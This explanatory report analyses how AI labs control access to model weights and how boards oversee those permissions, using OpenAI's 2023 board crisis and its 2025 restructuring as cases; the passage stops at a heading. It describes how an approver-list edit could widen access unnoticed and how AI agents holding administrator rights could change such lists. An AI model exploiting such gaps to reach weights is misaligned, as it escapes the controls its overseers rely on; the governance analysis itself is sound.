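# Board oversight and operational control of access permissions at AI labs

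## How access permissions work and what boards normally decide

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, stored in files on a company's computing clusters. Anyone who copies the files can run the model, so AI labs restrict who may read the weights and who may access the systems that train and run them. Executives, security staff and engineering leads make those decisions day to day. A board of directors oversees them, and some labs also have a trust or a nonprofit parent with formal power over the company. In this report, "governing body" means any of these, including a committee of the board.

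How permission software works and which decisions a board keeps for itself help determine which governing body would know if a chief executive or an infrastructure lead widened access to a lab's most capable model, and whether that body could reverse the change.

AI labs have to protect their model weights while still letting researchers work with them. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) puts unreleased weights at the top of the assets the company must protect, and adds that researchers still need enough access to be productive. Labs change access permissions constantly because the research keeps changing.

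### Policy, rule and grant

Access is controlled at three levels. The access policy is the written rule on who may reach which systems and with whose approval. The access rule is the software setting meant to enforce that policy. An access grant is one permission given to one person, group or AI agent. Someone can change any one of these without changing the other two.

Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) distinguished the first two levels in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A hospital's written policy might be that only authorized medical personnel may open a patient's record. Someone has to turn that policy into a rule that software can apply, such as blocking a request if the file's type is "patient medical record" and the person's type is "non-medical support staff".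 Hu and colleagues warn that written policies may be ambiguous and hard to encode, so whoever encodes them also decides what they mean in practice.

Their guide describes a method in which software compares facts about the person with facts about the file. In its recurring example, every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department can view the records of heart patients. A nurse gets this access through her job title and department, not by name, and loses it when somebody changes either entry. Whoever maintains the staff directory can therefore give a new person access to a file without changing the policy or the rule.

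Administrator rights let a person change access rules and other people's access grants. Someone with these rights but no grant to read the weights may still be able to create one. Hu and colleagues use the word metapolicy, "a policy about policies", for the instructions that govern the rules themselves, such as which rule takes precedence when two conflict. In their account, a central authority may issue these instructions, or several authorities inside one organization may each keep their own version.

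*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by the Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, includes an example of a scale for rating access by risk. Reading or altering data that is open to the whole company is low risk. Infrastructure access, which lets an administrator bypass normal controls, reduce logging or change encryption requirements, is high risk even for that same data. The chapter also describes how Google's programs use a shared framework to check whether X may access Y. The framework reads the rules from a separate configuration file, so an engineer can add a control by changing that file. Barrett and colleagues recommend this arrangement because it makes adding controls quick, though removing them is presumably just as quick. They expect the authorization policy to be among the most security-sensitive pieces of configuration a company has.

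### The second approver

Multi-party authorization requires a second person to approve a sensitive action before the system allows it. NIST's catalogue of security controls lists it as dual authorization. The entry, as reprinted in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, presents it as a defence against insider threats and suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. An insider here is anyone with legitimate access, including executives.

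In an early security post, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for two-party control over every system that develops, trains, hosts or deploys frontier models. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had built AccessManager, a service that routes each access request to approvers designated by policy. Access to storage that holds model weights requires multi-party approval, and access to sensitive resources expires unless someone renews it. OpenAI added that research sometimes requires exceptions, which other controls compensate for. It did not say who writes the policies that designate the approvers.

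Social pressure is the weak point of requiring a second approver. Barrett and colleagues observe that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior engineer or someone standing at their desk. They conclude that the system has little value unless people are able to say no. They suggest letting the approver refer the request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. The problem is worst when the request comes from a chief executive, because every available second approver and the security team work for the person asking.

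It also matters what the second person approves. An approver can inspect a single narrow command before agreeing to it, but when they approve someone's membership of a group that can reach production systems, they approve in advance whatever that person later does there.

### An invented access request

A hypothetical lab has a one-sentence written access policy: staff with a research need may read the weights of an unreleased model for up to 14 days if one of six named approvers agrees. A researcher who wants to study how the model represents deception files a request. An approver reads and approves it, and the system gives her access to the files. A month later, an administrator edits the list of approvers to include every engineering manager in the company.

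| Step | What the written policy controls | What only the software controls |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher asks to read the weights | She needs a research reason | Whether the form accepts a request without one |
| The approver agrees | What counts as a sufficient need | Whether the request reaches a listed approver at all |
| The system grants access | The intended limit of 14 days | The actual expiry date, and which files open |
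| The administrator changes who counts as an approver | The six names, but not who may edit the list | Whether one administrator can save the edit alone |

The policy matters most in the second step, because a person has to exercise judgment and the policy defines what to judge. In the third step, the configuration determines access. If someone entered 90 days, the researcher can read the weights for 90 days, regardless of the limit in the policy.

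The fourth step leaves the list of grants unchanged, because nobody has asked for the weights and nobody new can read them yet. The policy document still names six approvers, but the software now accepts an approval from any of several dozen managers. The next grant that one of them approves will look regular in every record the system keeps. A better policy would also state who may change the list of approvers. The administrator would be obliged as an employee to follow that rule, but the software would stop the edit only if somebody had also set it to require a second person's approval for changes to the list. OpenAI's 2024 post describes a similar safeguard for infrastructure code, where merging a change into the deployed version requires more than one person's approval.

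A chief executive can bring about the fourth step without administrator rights by instructing someone who has them.

### Emergency access, logs and reviews

Permission systems sometimes fail, and a failure can lock out the people who need to repair them. Engineers therefore keep an emergency route, often called "breakglass", that bypasses the authorization system entirely. Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting this route to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitoring every use and testing it regularly.

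Google goes further, according to an account of its production services that it last updated in June 2024. Even emergency access to the most critical services requires another person's approval. Staff who are eligible for a powerful role request temporary membership, which typically lasts less than a day. The one exception is for lockouts, when a person may act alone using keys stored offline on tamper-resistant hardware. The system records a complete transcript of any session that uses those keys. The account shows that a very large company can remove almost all access by people acting alone and still operate, but it covers Google's general infrastructure and does not establish how its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, guards model weights.

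Logs record who did what, but not always completely. If an engineer opens an unrestricted command session, a log entry that the session began reveals little about what the engineer did next. Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many of the tools that record such sessions. They also discuss who should read the logs. A teammate understands why a colleague might have needed an unusual file but may be a friend, while a central team is better placed to see a pattern across departments. They write that audits can become a formality without a culture of taking them seriously.

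In a periodic access review, an organization checks whether people still need the access they have. Under the NIST control for these reviews, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, organizations check the need for each privilege and remove or reassign it where necessary. NIST leaves open how often to do this and whose privileges to review, and its control on dual authorization leaves open which actions need two people. Because someone inside the company makes these choices, a lab can fully comply with the standard while reviewing rarely or narrowly.

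Such a review would probably miss the administrator's edit in the invented case if the reviewer only compared grants with approvals, because every grant has an approval. To catch the edit, the reviewer would have to compare the current list of approvers with the list in the written policy.

Boards that want assurance about access logs usually rely on internal audit rather than reading the logs themselves. Internal auditors test a company's controls and report to the board instead of to the managers they test. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of systems, which cover access controls, logging and the protection of weights, from audits of governance, which cover decision rights, escalation and the power to override controls. The edit to the approver list involves both, so an auditor of systems could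 confirm that the software checks every approval against the list without asking who was entitled to change it. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance at frontier labs yet covers governance and organizational controls.

### AI agents as holders of permissions

Software that acts on its own now holds much of the access inside a lab. An AI agent that writes code or runs experiments needs permission to reach files, tools and networks, just as an employee does. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, proposes applying to agents the standards that companies already use to identify people and programs. Each agent would have an identity separate from any human's, a link to the person it acts for, and a log of its actions.

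The draft is mostly a list of open questions, some of them hard. Under the principle of least privilege, nobody should have more access than the task requires, but an agent's task may not be predictable when someone starts the agent. An agent may also combine data from several sources into an answer that the person who asked has no right to see. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments it received, and its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites more on a rolling basis, so boards have no settled standard to measure their labs against.

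Access permissions became an urgent matter at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes models working inside the lab with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The company reduced standing privileges (permissions that stay in force even when no one is using them) and isolated risky workloads from the internet. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The post mentions no director or committee in this process, and it is difficult to see how one could act in that time.

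Agents complicate each step of the hypothetical request. The researcher might ask for access on behalf of an agent, which would then read the weights while she is asleep. An agent with administrator rights could edit the approver list. AI already plays a part in granting access. By 2024, OpenAI had added GPT-4 to AccessManager to suggest which role a user should request, with humans to catch wrong suggestions.

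### What boards keep and what they delegate

Delaware law, under which many large American companies incorporate, lets a board manage the business itself or direct others who do. In practice, boards direct others. They appoint a chief executive, approve a strategy and a budget, and leave the rest to management, which delegates further. Authority over a permissions file usually passes through several people before it reaches an administrator.

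Boards also divide their work among committees, small groups of directors that each handle a particular subject, such as the accounts, executive pay or, at some AI labs, safety. Most large listed US companies have eight to 12 directors and three or four committees, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. A committee's charter determines whether it can make decisions or only recommend them to the full board.

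A reserved matter is a decision that management may not take without approval from a governing body. Common examples are selling the company, issuing shares and borrowing large sums. The reservation may come from statute, the company's charter, an agreement with investors or a board resolution, and its source affects how easily it can be removed. A board can repeal its own resolution at its next meeting, while changing the charter usually requires shareholder approval as well. A company could also reserve decisions about access. For example, a lab could require a committee's consent before anyone adds approvers for its most capable model.

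A lab's legal form affects who sits on its board and what directors must consider, but it has much less effect on what they hear about access. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company, must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. This requirement changes how they consider decisions that reach the board, but does not bring more decisions to it. A trust's powers depend on the founding documents. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the company's directors. This kind of power affects access only indirectly, through the directors the trust chooses. A nonprofit parent is a separate organization with its own board and mission, and typically controls the company by appointing and removing directors. It may also have committees that oversee the company directly, as the OpenAI Foundation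 does.

### Four degrees of involvement

A governing body can be involved in a change to access in four degrees:

- *Told*: management informs the body, before or after the change, and the body's opinion has no formal effect.
- *Consulted*: management asks for the body's view before it decides, and may then go ahead regardless.
- *Must approve*: the change is unauthorized until the body consents. This makes it a reserved matter.
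- *Able to enforce*: the body can make its own decision take effect even if management resists.

Company documents do not always make the degree of board involvement obvious. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, material updates to the framework "will be presented" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight". On its face, this means the committee is *told*. The committee may object and management may listen, but the wording does not require the committee's consent before an update takes effect. The wording also does not deal specifically with access, and a list of approvers can be edited without changing the framework.

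A board can have a stronger degree of control without having the weaker ones. For example, a board that can dismiss the chief executive may still hear nothing about a change to an access rule. A committee may have the right to approve changes, but if the software does not enforce that right, an administrator can make a change first and the committee can only protest afterwards. To enforce a decision about access, a governing body needs to learn of the change and have someone with administrator rights who will carry out its instruction even if their own manager objects. A board's involvement may also differ by level. It might approve the access policy once a year, hear about the rules only when something goes wrong, and never see a grant.

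Almost any company would want staff, not directors, to approve individual access grants. Directors meet a few times a year, with perhaps an extra call in a crisis, while access changes daily. At Google, a temporary grant for a sensitive role usually expires within a day. A board that insisted on approving each grant would either halt the research or, more likely, sign whatever came before it. Directors also lack the context to tell whether an experiment on a model's internal representations requires the weights or could use a narrower interface, while an approver who works near the researchers often can. Detailed reports on who can access the weights would also be useful to a thief, which is a reason not to circulate them widely.

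Under ordinary delegation, no governing body would learn of a change the night it was made, and it could reverse the change only if someone chose to mention it. How concerning this should be depends on the kind of change. The case for delegation rests on volume, speed and technical context. These reasons are weaker for the rule that determines who may approve grants than for single grants, and weaker still for administrator rights. Gomez and colleagues rate governance structures and escalation authority as the slowest-changing part of what an auditor would examine. Approver lists change more often, because managers join and leave, so a board that asked to see every edit would still receive many routine ones. An edit that expands the list from six people to several dozen is rarer, and a director can ask why it happened without knowing anything about machine learning.

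## OpenAI in 2022 and 2023: a board that could dismiss the chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, using the strongest power most boards have. Four days later it agreed to take him back. Former directors, executives and the head of Microsoft have since given sworn accounts of the episode in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argues that the company abandoned its charitable purpose. His lawyers chose much of the testimony that is most critical of Altman.

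### What the board could decide

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, a structure it overhauled in 2025. By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Besides hiring and dismissing the chief executive, the board voted on large transactions. *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, a trial report by the local news site Piedmont Exedra, describes the testimony of Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023. She testified that she voted for the 2023 contract in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. She also described a proposed energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest.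 They disclosed the interest and did not vote.

According to OpenAI's public description of its structure, the board also decided when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most valuable work. This power affected who could use the technology, because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI.

These powers concerned contracts and outside partners. Nothing in the testimony suggests that directors decided which employees could read model weights. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers and does not manage the organization. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified the same day. She had joined in 2018 believing the structure could resist investor pressure, but it depended on management keeping the directors informed.

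### Launches and safety reviews

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Piedmont Exedra reported that her complaint about the lack of notice concerned the later release of GPT-4. The Daily Journal's version is more likely to be right, because Toner had told the same story on a podcast in May 2024. She was not a neutral witness by then, since she and McCauley had argued in *The Economist* that month that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024).

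OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, so managers may not have thought of it as a matter for directors. Toner seems to have stopped expecting to be told. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she testified.

Toner's evidence about safety reviews is more serious, because it covers what Altman told directors as well as what he left out. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint panel to review potentially risky models before release. It was called the Deployment Safety Board but was not a governing body. Toner said its procedures became "less slapdash" over time, though when she gave her deposition she still worried that the panel was fragile.

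In late 2022, by one account, Altman told the directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. The journalist Ronan Farrow gave this account when he and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* repeated it. Directors could evidently get documents by asking, but they had to know which ones to ask for.

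The same investigation described a 2022 test in India in which Microsoft gave users GPT-4 through its Bing search engine without telling them, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The Deployment Safety Board had not cleared the test, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Toner supported the claim about clearance in sworn testimony, saying she learned that Microsoft had released a version of the model without the panel's approval. The location and OpenAI's advice rest on the magazine's reporting.

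If OpenAI did object, Microsoft was responsible for the breach, and Altman can be faulted only for not promptly telling his directors. The test also exposed a weakness in the panel. Its approval was supposed to come before any release, but Microsoft could already run the model on its own service, and no access rule prevented it from releasing the model without that approval.

Accounts conflict over the review of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra, Toner testified that OpenAI released it without the panel's review and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had cleared a GPT model to skip review. But the website TokenFeed, a weak source, reported that she then made sure the panel reviewed the model. Sutskever said in an October 2025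 deposition that he did not know whether the panel had reviewed Turbo. The testimony shows a dispute over whether Altman misled colleagues about the review, but it does not establish whether the review took place.

OpenAI has responded mainly by denying that safety was the reason for the dismissal. According to ForkLog, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told staff that weekend that the cause was a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not safety or finances. Altman responded to the *New Yorker* investigation in a blog post on April 11, 2026. According to AI Directory, he admitted mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the 2023 dispute.

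The company's lawyers also challenged the evidence behind the decision. Under their questioning in his deposition, Sutskever conceded that much of what he had given the directors came secondhand from Murati, including the Turbo allegation. He had not checked it with the people involved, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. Lying about a safety process can justify dismissing a chief executive even when the product is harmless, but the directors needed to be sure he had lied.

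### The 2023 intrusion and a memo to directors

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from discussions on an employee forum. Two people told *The New York Times* that the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, which would mean the hacker took no weights (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, reprinted in The Star, 2024).

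In April 2023, OpenAI executives told employees at a company-wide meeting that a hacker had broken into an internal forum. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they also informed the board. They told neither the public nor the police, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed the hacker was a private individual without links to a foreign government.

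The same board reportedly learned of ChatGPT from social media. Management could tell the directors about operational matters it thought important enough, and it did so here after a security failure. It is unclear whether the directors heard before or after the staff, or how much detail they received.

A second report on security reached the board without going through management. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing harm from future AI systems, wrote to the directors, arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, saying he had leaked other information. He called the dismissal politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said that the company appreciated his concerns, that raising them had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed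 with many of his later claims. SecurityWeek judged the memo the more likely cause but cited no conclusive evidence.

The Star's article doesn't mention any response from the directors to the memo, though they may have questioned management in private. A board without its own security staff or internal audit team would have had to ask the executives Aschenbrenner was criticizing about his claims.

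### From dismissal to return

Sutskever told the court that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, Reuters reported. He said in his deposition that he had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He then wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, illustrated largely with screenshots from Murati, and sent it to them as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. The directors' case against Altman came largely from two of his senior staff.

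According to Brockman's timeline in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023), a co-founder texted Altman on the night of Thursday, November 16, and by noon on Friday Altman had learned on a video call that the board had dismissed him. The vote was 4–0. The public statement, quoted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), gave the reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors named Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay as an employee reporting to Murati, but he resigned within hours.

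Neither the board's statement nor the trial coverage mentions anyone disabling Altman's or Brockman's accounts. Companies usually withdraw a dismissed executive's access at once, so OpenAI may well have done this without anyone thinking it worth reporting. On Sunday, Altman posted a photograph of himself wearing a guest badge at OpenAI's office. He may have worn it because his ordinary building pass no longer worked, or as a joke, so the photograph is little evidence of whether he could still access the company's systems.

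Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and a large share of OpenAI's staff, The American Bazaar reported. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

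Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call with the heads of Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take charge of OpenAI. He said that he opposed the idea and the other directors were more receptive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly.

By Monday, November 20, the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new research team there. More than 750 OpenAI employees eventually signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors resigned and brought him back, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the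 curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

Sutskever told the jury that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary", as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported.

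### Microsoft's rights to the technology

Microsoft's offer to the staff was credible because it already had rights to most of what they would need. It had agreed to invest $13 billion over three deals, and it supplied the supercomputers and cloud services that OpenAI ran on. In return, according to Piedmont Exedra's account of Nadella's testimony, it received an exclusive licence to commercialize the technology, though OpenAI kept that right too. Microsoft also gained a say in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology, and the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. Those employees would count as insiders even though OpenAI did not employ them, but how much they could access is not public.

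In an interview on November 20, the day before the board agreed to rehire Altman, Nadella said that Microsoft could continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," he said (quoted in Windows Central). He also described Microsoft as "below them, above them and around them". When Musk's lawyer asked him about that phrase at trial, Nadella said he had been talking about the technology (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). He testified that the contract gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but no control over OpenAI (Redmond Magazine, 2026).

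A legal licence does not establish that Microsoft held its own copy of every model's weights. The India test shows that Microsoft could run at least one unreleased model, and Nadella's claim suggests that he expected no difficulty with the rest. Musk's complaint, reproduced by HackerNoon, alleges that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its promised investment by the time of the dismissal and could have crippled the nonprofit by withholding computing power. The testimony contains no evidence that Microsoft threatened to do so.

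Nadella influenced the choice of a new board, although he had no seat on it. He objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and he suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. GeekWire reported his testimony that Altman and others at OpenAI had consulted him and that the board could have ignored his views.

### Why the board lost

One explanation for the reversal is that the directors could dismiss the chief executive but lacked the operational control to make employees follow their orders. This explanation has some merit. The board's first interim chief executive wanted Altman back, and the board's information about the company came from people whose support it soon lost. If the directors had ordered a freeze on access to the weights, they would have needed an administrator willing to carry it out against the wishes of nearly all the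 other employees.

But the board never seems to have given such an order, so nobody refused one. The decisions it did make took effect. Altman stopped being chief executive on Friday, Murati took over, and Shear then replaced her. The directors could not keep the staff from leaving, however, and control of the permission system would not have helped. Employees could have resigned without any access to the weights, and Microsoft would still have had its licence, its computers and a subsidiary ready to hire them. A freeze might even have hastened the departures by stopping the work of anyone who was undecided.

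The better-supported explanation is that the board lost because the people and companies OpenAI depended on backed Altman. Sutskever said he changed sides because the company's survival was threatened. Employees were motivated by money as well as loyalty. Fortune (2023) reported that the dismissal endangered a sale in which they expected to cash in part of their stake. The directors had also done little to win support. Nadella testified that he had no warning and could not get a clear explanation from them afterwards.

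The outside review fits this explanation. In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had not expected to destabilize the company, but that they had acted hastily, without notifying key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever later attributed the haste to the board's inexperience.

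WilmerHale also concluded that concerns about product safety or security had not driven the decision. This is compatible with Toner's account, though some readers take it as a rebuttal. Her complaint was that Altman misinformed the board, and a director can lose trust in an executive over false statements about a safety review without believing that the product is dangerous. The summary does not mention the Deployment Safety Board, so it neither confirms nor refutes her examples. OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), and the committee that commissioned the work belonged to a board that existed because Altman had returned.

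No testimony, published finding or press account cited above describes a dispute over access to model weights. The most closely related matters are Microsoft's unapproved release of GPT-4, the theft of design details from the staff forum and the licence that made Microsoft's offer credible. Nobody is known to have tried to lock an executive out of the lab's models in November 2023, so the events of that month do not show whether a board can do so.

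The board's lack of reliable information is better documented, and it predated the crisis. Directors approved Microsoft's contract, but according to Toner they were not told about a major launch beforehand and could not rely on what Altman told them about safety reviews. Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* describes a plan OpenAI published in December 2023, under which executives would decide whether a model was safe to release and the board could reverse their decisions. An advisory group would send its safety reports to both the executives and the board, so directors would no longer depend on the chief executive for news of a review. The new board added an anonymous whistleblower hotline in March 2024. But directors would learn that someone had widened access to the weights only if one of the group's reports mentioned it or an employee reported it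 to the hotline.

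## OpenAI since 2025: the foundation and its Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company through a special class of shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan and obtained commitments from OpenAI before agreeing not to object. OpenAI made its commitments to California in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists most of them too.

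Under these commitments, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the foundation's board, has explicit authority over security practices. The commitments do not seem to have been written with access permissions in mind, so their effect on access depends on how broadly their general wording is read.

### What the foundation controls

The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign that opposed the restructuring and is run largely by staff of two advocacy groups.

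The company needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, which makes them reserved matters:

- amending its governance guidelines
- changing its stated mission
- merging, or selling material assets
- issuing more of the foundation's special shares
- creating other shares that carry votes for directors
- altering its charter or bylaws in ways that single out the foundation's shares for harm

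Selling the weights of a leading model might count as selling a material asset. Letting another hundred employees read them would not.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They could not reject a proposal to narrow access to the weights on the grounds that slower research would cost investors money. They could still reject it on the grounds that slower research would hurt the mission, and the two arguments may be hard to tell apart at a company that regards its own progress as good for humanity. The memorandum applies the rule only to directors, so it does not cover an engineering lead who edits a list of approvers.

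The nonprofit gave up one power over outside access: Microsoft's licence no longer excludes artificial general intelligence, as Not For Private Gain notes.

### How far the committee's powers reach

The committee at first had less authority and independence. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was among the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that year, according to OpenAI. Altman left the committee in September 2024. A board resolution dated September 15, 2024 sets out the committee's authority. OpenAI has not published it, but the memorandum quotes a phrase from it.

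The committee oversees and reviews "safety and security processes and practices" in connection with "model development and deployment". The clauses on the committee do not mention weights, permissions or staff access. Still, a written policy on who may read model weights is a security process on any ordinary reading, and the software settings that enforce it are a security practice. A single access grant is harder to describe as either. Because the wording includes development, it covers models that OpenAI has not released and therefore at least some internal use.

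Oversight and review alone would not let the committee block anything. Under the memorandum, the company and the foundation will also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. This could mean that the committee must consent before anyone widens access to the weights. More plausibly, it covers only what the committee was already approving in October 2025, which outsiders do not know, since a right to approve every security action would have directors signing off on routine software patches. The contract presumably settles the question, but OpenAI has not made the text public, though it promised California a copy.

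The committee can also require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Withdrawing some employees' access seems milder than halting a release, so the committee should be able to order it under this power. It is less clear whether the committee could order OpenAI to block everyone's access to an unreleased model, including researchers'. That could disrupt the company more than a delayed launch would, and OpenAI could argue that the clause was written for launches, since halting a release is the only example it gives. However, the committee's authority over development suggests that its power does extend to such an order.

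### What the committee can find out

Directors can use these powers only if they hear about a change. The memorandum gives the committee's chair the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security. These rights depend on what management gives the company's board, so if executives don't tell those directors about a new list of approvers, the chair isn't entitled to hear about it either.

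The committee can also require reports and information from management under OpenAI's safety framework, described below. As with Helen Toner's request for safety paperwork in 2022, this mainly helps a director who already suspects something. Neither the memorandum nor the framework's section on decision-making obliges anyone to notify the committee when access rules or administrator rights change.

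A committee with its own staff could look for such changes itself, and the memorandum provides for this, at least in principle. The company must give the foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models, research and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Under this clause, the committee could make a good case for having a security engineer compare the current approver list with the written policy every month.

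Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the commitment on resources. That rating is based on a lack of announcements, and the committee may be borrowing company employees or paying outside experts without publicizing it. Borrowed employees would still report to managers at the company they were helping to oversee.

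Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the *Musk v. Altman* trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not and called it a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders overlook the foundation's oversight role. But the question was about researchers, and a foundation without any could still have people checking the company's controls.

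The company also promised an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors. Internal auditors who tested access controls would normally report to a committee like this, and Kolter could attend its meetings. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists or of who sits on it.

### Notice to the attorneys general

The attorneys general have firmer rights to advance notice than the committee does, but on different subjects. The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own rights over the company. The same applies to moving either headquarters out of the state. California's attorney general must also get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Delaware's gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate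 governance.

| Change | Role of the foundation or its committee | Advance notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the company's mission | The foundation must approve in writing | At least 21 days |
| Moving a headquarters out of California | The foundation's consent | At least 21 days |
| Materially changing the committee's authority | The foundation's board sets that authority | Yes, with no fixed period |
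| Releasing a model | The committee can halt it | None specified |
| Adding people who can approve access to weights | The committee may have a right to approve; no stated duty to tell it | None specified |

OpenAI would therefore have to notify California before moving from San Francisco to Texas, but not before allowing every engineering manager to approve access to its most capable model. This makes some sense, because the attorneys general protect charitable assets and the nonprofit's control over them, and their lawyers are poorly placed to judge who should approve access.

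California's lawyers could still learn about access by asking. Senior people from the company must be available to meet them every quarter, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations for those meetings. These discussions are private. The notice requirement might also apply indirectly. If the committee currently approves the access policy, California should receive notice before the foundation takes that power away.

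### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

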